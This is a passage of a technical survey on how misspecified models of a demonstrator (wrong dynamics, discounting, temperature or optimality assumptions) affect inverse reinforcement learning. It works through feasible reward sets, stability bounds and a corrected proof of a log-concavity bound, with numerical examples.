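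Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, get a proportional bound by measuring how well the learned policy performs instead of how accurate the reward is. Their expert and learner act under different dynamics, like drivers of two cars that handle differently. The learner uses the maximum causal entropy model to look for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. Compared with learning from an expert who shares the learner's dynamics, the mismatch lowers the policy's performance by an amount at most proportional to the largest difference in transition probabilities and to the largest reward. They assume that rewards depend only on states, because the best action for reaching a goal may differ between the two environments.

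Viano and colleagues also propose an algorithm for such mismatches, which trains the policy against the worst dynamics within a chosen distance of the learner's own. They report that it performs more steadily than the standard algorithm when the dynamics differ. This makes the policy more robust, but the reward remains ambiguous.

### Restricting the rewards the learner considers

Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner might avoid both theorems by considering only a set of rewards in which no two are interchangeable under one setting and very different under another. They give two examples in the longer paper.

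The first allows rewards to depend on the state and action but not on the next state. Two such rewards can't differ by successor redistribution alone, so the dynamics theorem no longer applies directly. Some ambiguity remains for the usual models, however, because shaping can still add the *expected* potential of the next state. Suppose the learner assumes that an action leads to state $s_1$ 50 percent of the time, when the true figure is 51 percent, and the agent always leaves $s_1$ after one step. With a discount rate of 0.95, adding 47.5 to the reward for the action and subtracting 100 from the reward for every action in $s_1$ leaves the first action's value unchanged under the learner's probabilities but lowers it by 0.95 under the true ones.

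Their other example allows only rewards that are zero for all transitions except one. No two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, so the proof of the discount theorem does not apply. Skalse and Abate had already explained that this restriction works only because the discount rate then no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the discount rate can still affect this when outcomes are random. For example, an agent might choose between a sure route to the rewarded transition and a gamble that has a 50% chance of getting there four steps sooner, with no second chance if it fails. The sure route is better at a discount rate of 0.9 and worse at 0.8.

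A restriction also helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Suppose a patient values the two possible outcomes of a treatment at −99 and 101, and believes the odds are 51:49 in favour of the bad one. The patient then expects the treatment to be worth −1 and tends to refuse it. A learner that allows rewards to depend only on states and actions infers a unique value of −1 for the treatment. Its restriction rules out the true reward, which depends on the outcome. If the odds are really 50:50, as the learner assumes, the treatment is worth 1 by the patient's own values, but the learner still values it at −1.

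Skalse and Abate acknowledge this drawback and conclude that restricting the set of rewards leaves their overall results mostly unchanged. On any restricted set, a Boltzmann model with the wrong dynamics ranks policies exactly right only if, for every reward in the set, the wrong dynamics affect behaviour in the same way as a change in $\beta$.

### Why a wrong temperature is harmless

Unlike these errors, a wrong $\beta$ (often called the temperature parameter) only rescales the inferred reward, which STARC ignores. Suppose the learner assumes $\beta_1$ and the demonstrator follows $\beta_2$. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies $Q^*$ by the same constant, so

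$$\beta_2\, Q^*_{R} \;=\; \beta_1\, Q^*_{(\beta_2/\beta_1)R} .$$

The demonstrator therefore behaves exactly as the learner's model predicts for someone whose reward is $\beta_2/\beta_1$ times as large.

The same holds for the entropy weight in the maximum causal entropy model. If $H(\pi)$ is the total discounted entropy of a policy $\pi$, then maximising $J(\pi) + \alpha_2 H(\pi)$ gives the same policy as maximising $(\alpha_1/\alpha_2)J(\pi) + \alpha_1 H(\pi)$, because the second expression is the first multiplied by the positive constant $\alpha_1/\alpha_2$.

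Skalse and Abate prove that the ranking also stays correct if the temperature depends on the reward as a whole, as it would for a person who chooses more carefully when more is at stake. But the same temperature must apply in every state. If someone is more careful at work than at home, a learner who assumes equal care will overestimate how much they want things at work compared with things at home.

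Only the discount rate and the transition function determine which rewards are interchangeable. The discount rate determines what counts as potential shaping, and the transition function determines what counts as successor redistribution. An error in either one therefore creates a reward like $R^\dagger$. A wrong temperature is harmless because it does not change which rewards are interchangeable.

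A cap on the size of rewards can remove this protection. If the true entropy weight is 0.1 and the learner assumes 1, it needs a reward ten times as large as the true one to explain the same behaviour. A cap that limits the error from a wrong discount rate may exclude that reward. The learner must then infer a reward that fits the behaviour less well and may rank policies differently from the true one.

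## What changes if the demonstrator is assumed to be exactly optimal?

If the demonstrator is assumed to be exactly optimal, the model has no temperature parameter to get wrong. A perfect optimiser takes an action only if no other is better, so the inference depends on which actions the demonstrator ever takes, not how often it takes them. This leaves more candidate rewards than the noisily rational models do, so some researchers infer the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal, instead of a single reward.

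*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) studies how much this set changes when the learner is slightly wrong about the policy or the environment. The tasks have a fixed number of steps $T$ and no discounting. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may depend on the step, the state and the action, but not on the next state.

### A penalty plus shaping

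A reward belongs to the feasible set exactly when it has the form

$$r_t(s,a) = -\,\zeta_t(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi_t(a\mid s)=0\} \;+\; V_t(s)-\sum_{s'}\tau_t(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $\zeta_t(s,a)\ge 0$, $V_{T+1}=0$, and the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the demonstrator never takes the action and 0 otherwise. $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ at step $t$. The terms with $V$ are potential shaping, averaged over next states. They make every action equally good, and the penalty $\zeta$ then makes the untaken actions worse by any amount, including zero.

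With one state, one step and a demonstrator who always takes A, the formula gives $r_A=V$ and $r_B=V-\zeta$, so the feasible set is every pair of rewards with $r_A\ge r_B$. This includes (1, −1). It also includes (0, 0), because the zero reward makes every policy optimal and so belongs to every feasible set.

### One action in a million

Now suppose the demonstrator takes B once in a million times. B then counts as optimal, so only rewards with $r_A=r_B$ remain possible. This rules out (1, −1), and the nearest remaining reward, (0, 0), differs from it by 1 in each entry. The change would be just as large if the demonstrator took B once in a billion times.

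If the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally in every state, the penalty terms drop out of the formula and only shaping remains, so every remaining reward is trivial. A learner who assumes exact optimality and watches a noisily rational demonstrator for long enough will therefore learn nothing about what the demonstrator wants, however reliable the demonstrator is.

Missing an action does less harm than seeing a mistaken one. If A and B are equally good but the learner never sees B, it wrongly allows a penalty on B. The set is then too large, but it still contains the true reward. An action taken with a probability of one in a million has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in a million observations. Metelli and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed to estimate the set accurately grows without limit as the probability of the demonstrator's rarest action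 approaches zero, so they assume a known minimum for that probability.

Gaps in the records can have the same effect as mistakes by the demonstrator. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, the doctors appear to give different treatments to identical patients. Assuming that the doctors are exactly optimal then implies that the treatments are equally good, even though the doctors chose the better treatment for each patient.

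### How far apart two sets are

To compare two feasible sets, Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance:

$$d_{\mathrm H}(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})=\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\,\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\|r-\hat r\|_\infty,\;\; \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\,\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}\|r-\hat r\|_\infty\Big\}.$$

Here $\|r-\hat r\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any single entry. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other set. It cannot exceed 1, because every set contains the zero reward and no entry is larger than 1.

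Let $\pi$ and $\tau$ be the true policy and transition function, and $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\tau$ the learner's versions. Metelli and colleagues prove that

$$d_{\mathrm H}(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})\le\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho},$$

$$\rho=\max_{t,s,a}\,(T-t+1)\Big(\big|\mathbf 1\{\pi_t(a\mid s)=0\}-\mathbf 1\{\hat\pi_t(a\mid s)=0\}\big|+\big\|\tau_t(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat\tau_t(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1\Big).$$

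If only one of the two policies ever takes the action, the indicators differ by 1. Then $\rho$ and the bound are both at least 1, so the bound adds nothing to what we already knew. The theorem is informative only when the two policies take exactly the same actions, and then only the error in the transition probabilities matters. Suppose the task has ten steps, each action has two outcomes, and the learner's probabilities are off by 0.1 percentage points. Then $\rho$ is at most 0.02 and the sets are at most 0.04 apart.

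For this case, the proof takes any reward in the true set, keeps its $V$ and $\zeta$, and recomputes the reward with the learner's transition function. The new reward is feasible for the learner and differs from the original by at most some $\epsilon\le\rho$, because later values are bounded by the number of steps left. Some entries may fall outside the range from −1 to 1, so the proof divides every entry by $1+\epsilon$. The total change is then at most $2\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$.

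### Restrictions that create instability

Many algorithms allow only certain kinds of reward. Metelli and colleagues give three examples in which restricting the rewards makes the feasible set unstable, although the restriction had looked like a possible remedy for errors in the dynamics.

Suppose rewards depend only on the state. In a two-step task, action A leads to state $s_+$ with probability 51 percent and to $s_-$ otherwise, while B leads to each with probability 50 percent. The demonstrator takes A, so $s_+$ must be worth at least as much as $s_-$. A learner who thinks that A leads to $s_+$ only 49 percent of the time concludes the reverse. If the true rewards are 1 for $s_+$ and −1 for $s_-$, the nearest reward the learner allows is 0 for both. The sets of rewards allowed by the true model and the learner's model are therefore 1 apart, the largest possible distance. The distance stays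 the same however close the two models' probabilities for A are, as long as they lie on opposite sides of 50 percent.

Without the restriction, the learner could explain the same choice by adding 0.01 to the reward for taking A and subtracting 0.01 from the reward for taking B, so the unrestricted sets are only about 0.02 apart. Small adjustments to the rewards for actions can compensate for a small error in the dynamics, but the restriction rules out such adjustments.

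Requiring the reward to be the same at every step has a similar effect. Suppose the demonstrator starts in $s_0$, takes B, and then takes A if still there. The second step is the last, so the reward for A must be at least as high as the reward for B. Taking B first is then optimal only if B leads somewhere at least as good as A does. If B is slightly more likely than A to keep the demonstrator in $s_0$, then $s_0$ must be at least as good as the other state, $s_1$. If the learner thinks B is slightly less likely to do so, $s_1$ must be at least as good as $s_0$. Metelli and colleagues show that the two sets of compatible rewards are at least 0.25 apart, using rewards of 1 for A and 0.5 in $s_1$. Replacing the 0.5 with −1 raises the distance to 1.

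Their last restriction requires the demonstrator's action to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. Suppose A leads to $s_+$ 51 percent of the time and B 50 percent, and the agent then stays where it lands for 100 steps. A can be better than B by at most 2 immediately and by another 2 over the later steps, so a margin of 4 is just achievable. A learner who thinks that A also leads to $s_+$ 50 percent of the time finds that the later rewards cancel. No reward then gives a margin above 2, and the feasible set is empty. (The published example sets the learner's probability at 49 percent, but then a higher reward for $s_-$ restores the margin. It also needs a rule against ties, which the published definition permits.)

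### Close sets, distant rewards

The stability theorem guarantees that some reward in the learner's set lies near the true one, but a learner who has to return a single reward may pick a different one. In the 51 percent example, the unrestricted sets nearly coincide, but a learner who prefers state-only rewards whenever one fits will switch from favouring $s_+$ to favouring $s_-$. A learner who always picks the smallest feasible reward avoids such jumps, but only because that reward is always zero.

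This is why the theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that any error in the transition function can leave a STARC distance of 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. Skalse and Abate require every reward that fits the behaviour to be close to the true one, while Metelli and colleagues require only one such reward to be close. The two results also use different measures of closeness. When preferences are weak, a small change in each entry of the reward can reverse the ranking of policies, so two rewards can be close entry by entry but far apart in STARC distance.

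Metelli and colleagues show that if two rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$ in every entry, the best policy for one loses at most $2T\epsilon$ under the other. With ten steps ($T = 10$) and $\epsilon = 0.04$, the loss is at most 0.8, on a scale where total rewards run from −10 to 10. This bound covers only a reward close to the true one. Metelli and colleagues leave open what the set's accuracy implies for the reward an algorithm selects from it.

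In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli propose selecting the centroid of the set of feasible rewards, which is roughly its average. They also show that the alternative of choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all feasible rewards can fail if the rewards have no size limit. The set can then contain arbitrarily large rewards that make every policy optimal in the original environment but not in a new one, so every policy has an infinite worst-case loss in the new environment.

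Even with no error in the model of the demonstrator, the feasible set can contain very different rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that, except with one state and two actions, the optimality model is not $\varepsilon$-robust to any misspecification once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. This is because optimal behaviour does not show how the demonstrator ranks the suboptimal actions. With three actions, the rewards (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 0, 0.99) both make the first action the only optimal choice, but their STARC distance is 0.86. With 101 actions, two rewards with the same best action can be more than 0.99 apart.

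### When no demonstrator is optimal

One way to avoid the jump is to let demonstrators fall short of the optimum by a stated amount. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) does this in part, adding imperfect demonstrators but still requiring one who is exactly optimal. If an imperfect demonstrator takes B and is known to lose at most 0.1 by doing so, then B is at most 0.1 worse than A, which shrinks the feasible set.

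Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop that requirement. They describe each demonstrator $k$ by $d_k$, the discounted share of time spent on each state-action pair, and by a declared tolerance $\varepsilon_k$. A reward is feasible if, for every demonstrator,

$$\max_{d}\, r^\top d - r^\top d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k ,$$

where the maximum is over all policies. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

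With a tolerance of one in a million, the demonstrator who takes B once in a million times no longer causes a jump in the inferred reward. The reward (1, 0) stays feasible, and B can be better than A by at most about a millionth. More frequent mistakes need a larger tolerance, which leaves more doubt about the reward. If the demonstrator takes A 75 percent of the time, keeping (1, 0) feasible requires a tolerance of 0.25, which also allows rewards under which B is better by up to a third.

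Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the gap, the most that the truly optimal policy $d^*$ could lose under any feasible reward. If the declared tolerances are correct, they prove that

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\min_{(d,\varepsilon)}\big\{\|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon\big\},$$

where $(d,\varepsilon)$ can be any weighted average of the demonstrators and their tolerances. For the 75 percent demonstrator the bound is 0.75 and the actual gap is a third. They also show that every feasible reward lies within $C$ times the gap of some reward that makes $d^*$ optimal. The constant $C$ depends only on the environment, but they do not give its value.

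The meaning of these numbers depends on the scale of the rewards. If a reward has no entry above 0.1, no policy can lose more than 0.1 under it, so it passes a tolerance of 0.1 whatever the demonstrators do, even if it ranks the optimal policy last. A small gap limits the absolute loss but does not guarantee the right ranking. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also gives a guarantee on lost reward for noisily rational demonstrators. If they behave in every environment as the model predicts for one nearby reward, the mismatch adds only their own suboptimality to the loss.

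Another theorem by Kim and colleagues is meant to work without any near-optimal demonstrator, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task. It guarantees a gap of at most $\delta$, but its condition is very hard to meet. It requires that, for every reward under which the optimal policy loses more than $\delta$, some demonstrator does worse than the optimal policy. If all the reward is on an action that the optimal policy never takes, that policy earns nothing, so no demonstrator can do worse. The theorem therefore cannot give a $\delta$ below the largest share of time that any policy could spend on such an action. In the 20-by-20 grid from their experiments, that share is about 0.6, because an agent can walk to a central cell and stay there.

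The experimental results were much better than this. Each demonstrator knew one of 20 shortcuts across the grid. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while with a maximum entropy method it only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. These figures describe one reward, which the algorithm selected from the feasible set by maximising the difference between the demonstrators and a poor baseline policy, so they do not show how bad the other rewards in the set were.

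Kim and colleagues also prove that likelihood methods can fail where the feasible set does well. Suppose there are two actions, and one demonstrator almost always takes the right one, while three others, with a declared tolerance of 1, always take the wrong one. A tolerance of 1 imposes no constraint, so those three have no effect on the feasible set. A maximum entropy learner that treats all four as equally reliable follows the majority and infers the largest possible preference for the wrong action. If the learner assigned the three a reliability $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 1, it would take about 140 such demonstrators to produce a similar mistake.

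The feasible set depends just as heavily on correct tolerances. If the tolerance for the 75 percent demonstrator is 0.1 instead of 0.25, the set excludes every reward under which A is better by more than 0.4, including the true reward (1, 0). When the right tolerances are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance on validation data.

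## When does the reward error shrink with the model error?

A learner that fits a reward by maximum likelihood needs no declared tolerances, but it does need the likelihood to fall quickly enough as the reward parameters move away from their best values. Hong and colleagues turn this requirement into their positive theorem. If it holds with a constant $c>0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;d^{\,\mathrm w}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi).$$

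The left side is the squared parameter distance, averaged over the datasets the demonstrator might produce. The right side contains the weighted policy divergence, which is the KL divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. For example, with $c=0.25$, a divergence of 0.0002 limits the expected squared error to 0.0016.

### What strong log-concavity requires

The condition is strong log-concavity. Write $\ell(\theta)$ for the log-probability of some action in some state. For every such action and state, and for any two parameter values $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the condition requires

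$$\ell(\theta)+\nabla\ell(\theta)^\top(\theta'-\theta)-\ell(\theta')\;\ge\;\frac c2\,\|\theta'-\theta\|_2^2 .$$

The first two terms give the tangent to the log-probability at $\theta$. The log-probability must therefore drop below its tangent by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance. In other words, it must curve downward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative $-c$. (The published formula has the sign of $\theta'-\theta$ reversed in the gradient term.)

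A curve like this has at most one peak, so once increasing $\theta$ starts to make an action less likely, increasing it further cannot make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues find this natural, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla if chocolate becomes even more rewarding.

The condition also rules out flat stretches, and this requirement is harder to satisfy. In the two-action example with entropy weight $\alpha=1$, let $\theta=r_A-r_B$ and let $p$ be the probability of A. The log-probabilities of A and B both have second derivative $-p(1-p)$. The curvature $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model demonstrator chooses A half the time, 0.0099 when they choose it 99 percent of the time, and close to zero when their preference is very strong. No positive $c$ works for every $\theta$, so the learner has to limit the range of $\theta$. If $\theta$ is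 between $-4.6$ and $4.6$, $c$ is about 0.0099.

Hong and colleagues also give a 3-by-3 gridworld in which the log-probability has two peaks. An agent starts in the centre cell, moves are deterministic and there is no discounting. Going up is worth $\max(\theta,\,10-\theta)$ and is the best action only when $\theta$ is at most 4 or at least 6. This happens if going up leads to two goals, worth $\theta$ and $10-\theta$, and the alternative is worth 6. With only these options, a noisily rational agent goes up 98 percent of the time at $\theta=0$, 27 percent at $\theta=5$ and 98 percent again at $\theta=10$. This is ordinary behaviour for an agent that heads for whichever goal is worth more.

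Skalse and Abate call the condition "rather opaque" and object that Hong and colleagues hardly examine when it holds. Hong and colleagues expect many natural biases to satisfy it but do not calculate $c$ for any.

### A gap in the published proof

The published proof compares two learners with the same dataset. One knows the demonstrator's true rule $\pi^*$ and infers $\theta^*$, while the other assumes $\tilde\pi$ and infers $\tilde\theta$. Each estimate minimises that learner's average negative log-likelihood, so strong log-concavity gives one inequality for each learner. Adding them and regrouping the terms gives

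$$c\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t;\theta^*)}{\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\theta^*)}\;-\;\frac1n\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t;\tilde\theta)}{\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\tilde\theta)} .$$

Over many datasets, the log-ratio at $\theta^*$ averages to the weighted policy divergence. Hong and colleagues treat the log-ratio at $\tilde\theta$ as a KL divergence too, and drop it because a KL divergence is never negative. But a log-ratio averages to a KL divergence only if the actions come from the distribution in the numerator. Here the numerator is the demonstrator's policy under reward $\tilde\theta$, while the recorded actions come from a demonstrator whose reward is $\theta^*$. The average can therefore be negative, and dropping the term then makes the bound too small.

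This happens in the two-action example. Suppose the demonstrator is indifferent, so $\theta^*=0$, but a habit adds 0.04 to the log-odds of A and they choose it 51 percent of the time. With unlimited data the learner infers $\tilde\theta=0.04$. A demonstrator who really had that reward, plus the habit, would choose A 52 percent of the time. The log-ratio at $\tilde\theta$ therefore averages

$$0.51\log\frac{0.52}{0.51}+0.49\log\frac{0.48}{0.49}\approx-0.0002 ,$$

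and the right side of the inequality is 0.0004, twice what Hong and colleagues keep. Their final bound is still correct here, because they also multiply by $2/c$ where the sum of the two inequalities only requires $1/c$. The two slips cancel.

The proof also uses $\theta^*$ in two senses. Hong and colleagues define it as the estimate a learner with the correct model would get from the dataset. That estimate varies from dataset to dataset, but they take averages as if it were fixed. If $\theta^*$ is instead the true reward, the theorem cannot hold for finite data, because a correct model would make the right side zero while the learner would still make some error.

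### A direct proof

With unlimited data, there is a shorter argument that avoids these problems. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters, and let $L(\theta)$ be the expected negative log-likelihood under the assumed model when the actions come from the demonstrator. It splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{s\sim w^*}\big[H(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*))\big]}_{\text{does not depend on }\theta}+\;\mathbb E_{s\sim w^*}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

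No choice of $\theta$ can bring the loss below the entropy of the demonstrator's own choices. At the true parameters, the loss is above this floor by exactly the weighted policy divergence. So the parameters $\bar\theta$ that minimise the loss can improve on the true ones by at most that amount. If $L$ curves upward by at least $c$ everywhere, its value at a distance $x$ from the minimum is at least $cx^2/2$ higher. Together,

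$$\frac c2\,\|\bar\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\;\le\;L(\theta^*)-L(\bar\theta)\;\le\;d^{\,\mathrm w}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi),$$

which is the bound Hong and colleagues wanted.

The argument uses only the curvature of the assumed model, averaged over the states and actions that the demonstrator produces, so the demonstrator's own rule does not have to be log-concave or even smooth. It may have spikes around particular actions, because with unlimited data those actions get only a small weight, in proportion to how often the demonstrator takes them.

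Finite data add a sampling error. When the demonstrator chooses about evenly between two actions, $n$ choices give an expected squared error of about $4/n$ even if the model is right. With 100 choices that is 0.04, compared with 0.0016 from the habit. The two errors are equal at about 2,500 choices.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same $1/n$ rate for multi-step problems in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the learner assumes maximum causal entropy. Their result allows a wrong model, since it bounds the distance to the best-fitting parameters $\bar\theta$ and not to the true ones. Combining it with the direct argument gives, for large enough $n$,

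$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,d^{\,\mathrm w}(\pi^*,\tilde\pi)}{c}}\;+\;O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate from $n$ recorded trajectories. More data shrink only the last term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that no method can beat the $1/n$ rate for the squared error when the model is correct and the dynamics are deterministic.

### Why averaging the curvature helps

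Ordinary noisily rational models often break strong log-concavity for single actions and satisfy it on average. The gridworld is an example. Suppose the learner assumes maximum causal entropy with $\alpha=1$ and records the whole path, including which goal the agent picks after going up. The log-probability of going up and then picking the goal worth $\theta$ is

$$\theta-\log\big(e^{\theta}+e^{10-\theta}+e^{6}\big).$$

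This function is concave, although the log-probability of going up still has two peaks. The other two possible paths also have concave log-probabilities. The choice between the goals provides the information missing from the first move. For $\theta$ between 0 and 10, the curvature is at least 0.018, so the bound applies to the example that Hong and colleagues give as an exception.

The log-likelihood of a path is also concave in $\theta$ in any deterministic problem of this kind without discounting. The log-probability of an action is its soft score minus the soft value of the current state, divided by $\alpha$. The soft score includes the soft value of the next state, which cancels against the value subtracted at the next step when the log-probabilities are summed along the path. This leaves the total reward along the path minus the soft value of the starting state, divided by $\alpha$.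 The total reward is linear in $\theta$ and the soft value is convex, so the difference is concave.

With random transitions the cancellation is exact only on average, because the score contains the average value of the possible next states and the agent lands in just one of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with a two-step problem. Action $a$ always leads to state $y$, while $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. The agent then chooses again, and $a$ now earns $\theta_x$ in $x$ or $\theta_y$ in $y$, while $b$ earns nothing. In the single observed path, the agent picks $b$, lands in $y$ and picks $a$. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at $(\theta_x,\theta_y)=(2,4)$ and 1.48 at $(-4,2)$, but 1.64 halfway between them, so it is not convex.

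If the learner's transition function is correct, lucky and unlucky transitions average out over many paths and the expected loss is convex, even if the demonstrator is mistaken about the transition function. If the learner is mistaken, the transitions do not average out as its model predicts, and the expected loss may not be convex.

For rewards that are linear in the parameters, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show how to calculate the curvature of the expected loss. It equals the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about a parameter:

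$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\sum_t\mathbb E_{\tilde\pi_\theta}\big[A_t A_t^\top\big].$$

The vector $A_t$ measures how much more of each feature the chosen action leads to than the average action in the same state. In the two-action example, the formula gives $p(1-p)$, as before. The expectation is taken under the assumed model's policy $\tilde\pi_\theta$, so the learner can calculate it without knowing the demonstrator's biases.

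The curvature also cannot change abruptly. With two actions and $\alpha=1$, moving $\theta$ by a distance $d$ changes the curvature by a factor of at most $e^d$. Suppose the learner infers $\theta=3.9$, where the curvature is 0.0196. If the true preference is within 0.7 of this value, the curvature anywhere between them is at least 0.0097. The learner can therefore estimate $c$, but not the weighted policy divergence, which depends on the reward it is trying to find.

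### How tight is the bound?

The two-action example allows an exact comparison. In each row of the table, the learner knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly, and $c$ is the smallest curvature between the true and inferred preferences.

| Model predicts A | Demonstrator chooses A | KL divergence | $c$ | Squared error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
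| 99% | 98% | 0.0039 | 0.0099 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 98.9% | 99.9% | 0.0077 | 0.0010 | 5.8 | 15.3 |

In the 50 percent case, the error equals the bound to leading order, so the factor $2/c$ cannot be smaller in general. Near certainty, the curvature changes a lot between the true and inferred preferences. The bound uses the smallest curvature throughout, so it is too high by a factor of 1.6 in one case and 2.6 in the other.

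The bound that Hong and colleagues describe as linear is linear in the *squared* error. The error it allows therefore grows as the square root of the divergence, so halving that error requires a divergence four times smaller. With $c=0.25$, the bound on the error is 0.04 at a divergence of 0.0002 and 0.4 at a divergence of 0.02. A strong-convexity argument in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar result, with the bias falling as the square root of the error in the learner's beliefs about a state it cannot fully observe.

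The reward error shrinks with the square root of the KL divergence, but a small KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in probabilities. The reward error therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to that difference. If the habit changes the probability of choosing A by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the divergence falls a hundredfold, to 0.000002, and the reward error falls tenfold, to 0.004.

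The same model error causes a larger reward error when the demonstrator is noisier. With $\alpha=10$, choosing A 51 percent of the time implies a preference of 0.4 instead of 0.04. In the bound, the curvature at indifference falls from 0.25 to 0.0025.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong discounting

Hong and colleagues apply their theorem to two biases. The first is a false belief about the dynamics. For instance, people who overestimate their control over events act as if likely outcomes were even more likely. Hong and colleagues model this by raising each transition probability to a power and rescaling, so a power of 2 turns odds of 70:30 into about 84:16. The second bias is myopia, where the demonstrator discounts future rewards too heavily when planning.

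Let $\tau^*$ and $\gamma^*$ be the demonstrator's transition function and discount rate, and $\tilde\tau$ and $\tilde\gamma$ the ones in the learner's model. Let $\Delta$ be the largest value of $\|\tau^*(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde\tau(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1$ over all states and actions. If there are $|\mathcal A|$ actions and no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, Hong and colleagues' corollaries for wrong dynamics and wrong discounting are

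$$d^{\,\mathrm w}\le\frac{2|\mathcal A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad d^{\,\mathrm w}\le\frac{2|\mathcal A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*| .$$

Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are very large. Hong and colleagues' gridworld experiments have 5 actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98. With these values, moving half a percentage point of probability from one outcome to another gives $\Delta=0.01$ and a bound of 750 on the divergence. If the demonstrator instead discounts at 0.97 rather than 0.98, the bound is 500.

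A bound on soft scores in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* implies that, with these settings, the model never gives an action a log-probability below about −380. The divergence therefore can't exceed about 380, whoever the demonstrator is, and we can't learn anything about the demonstrator from either number.

The same work shows that soft values can be as large as $(R_{\max}+\log|\mathcal A|)/(1-\gamma)$, because the entropy bonus can add as much as $\log|\mathcal A|$ at every step. The proofs of the corollaries leave this term out, but this is harmless because the term raises the highest and lowest possible values equally and a policy depends only on differences between scores.

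Working with these differences from the start gives a better bound. Let $D(s,a)$ be the demonstrator's soft score for an action minus the model's, and let $W$ be the gap between the largest and smallest values of $D$. In each state, the demonstrator's policy is the model's policy with every probability multiplied by $e^{D}$ and rescaled. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

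$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\tilde\pi)=\log\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi^*}\Big[e^{-(D-\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[D])}\Big]\;\le\;\frac{W^2}{8}.$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about mean-zero random variables confined to an interval of width $W$. In the two-action example, the habit shifts the log-odds by $W=0.04$, and $0.04^2/8 = 0.0002$, which matches the divergence found earlier.

It remains to limit $W$. The model's soft values differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ between states. An error of $\Delta$ in the transition probabilities moves at most $\Delta/2$ of probability from one outcome to another, so it changes the expected next value by at most $\Delta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in either direction. Errors at later steps add up and contribute another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The argument for the discount rate is similar, and the results are

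$$W\le\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad W\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*| .$$

The number of actions no longer appears in the bound. The divergence also never exceeds $W$, which is the tighter limit when $W$ is above 8. With the gridworld's settings, the bounds compare as follows.

| Error in the dynamics, $\Delta$ | Hong and colleagues' bound | Smaller of $W$ and $W^2/8$ |
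|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 750 | 147 |
| 0.001 | 75 | 14.7 |
| 0.0001 | 7.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.00001 | 0.75 | 0.0027 |

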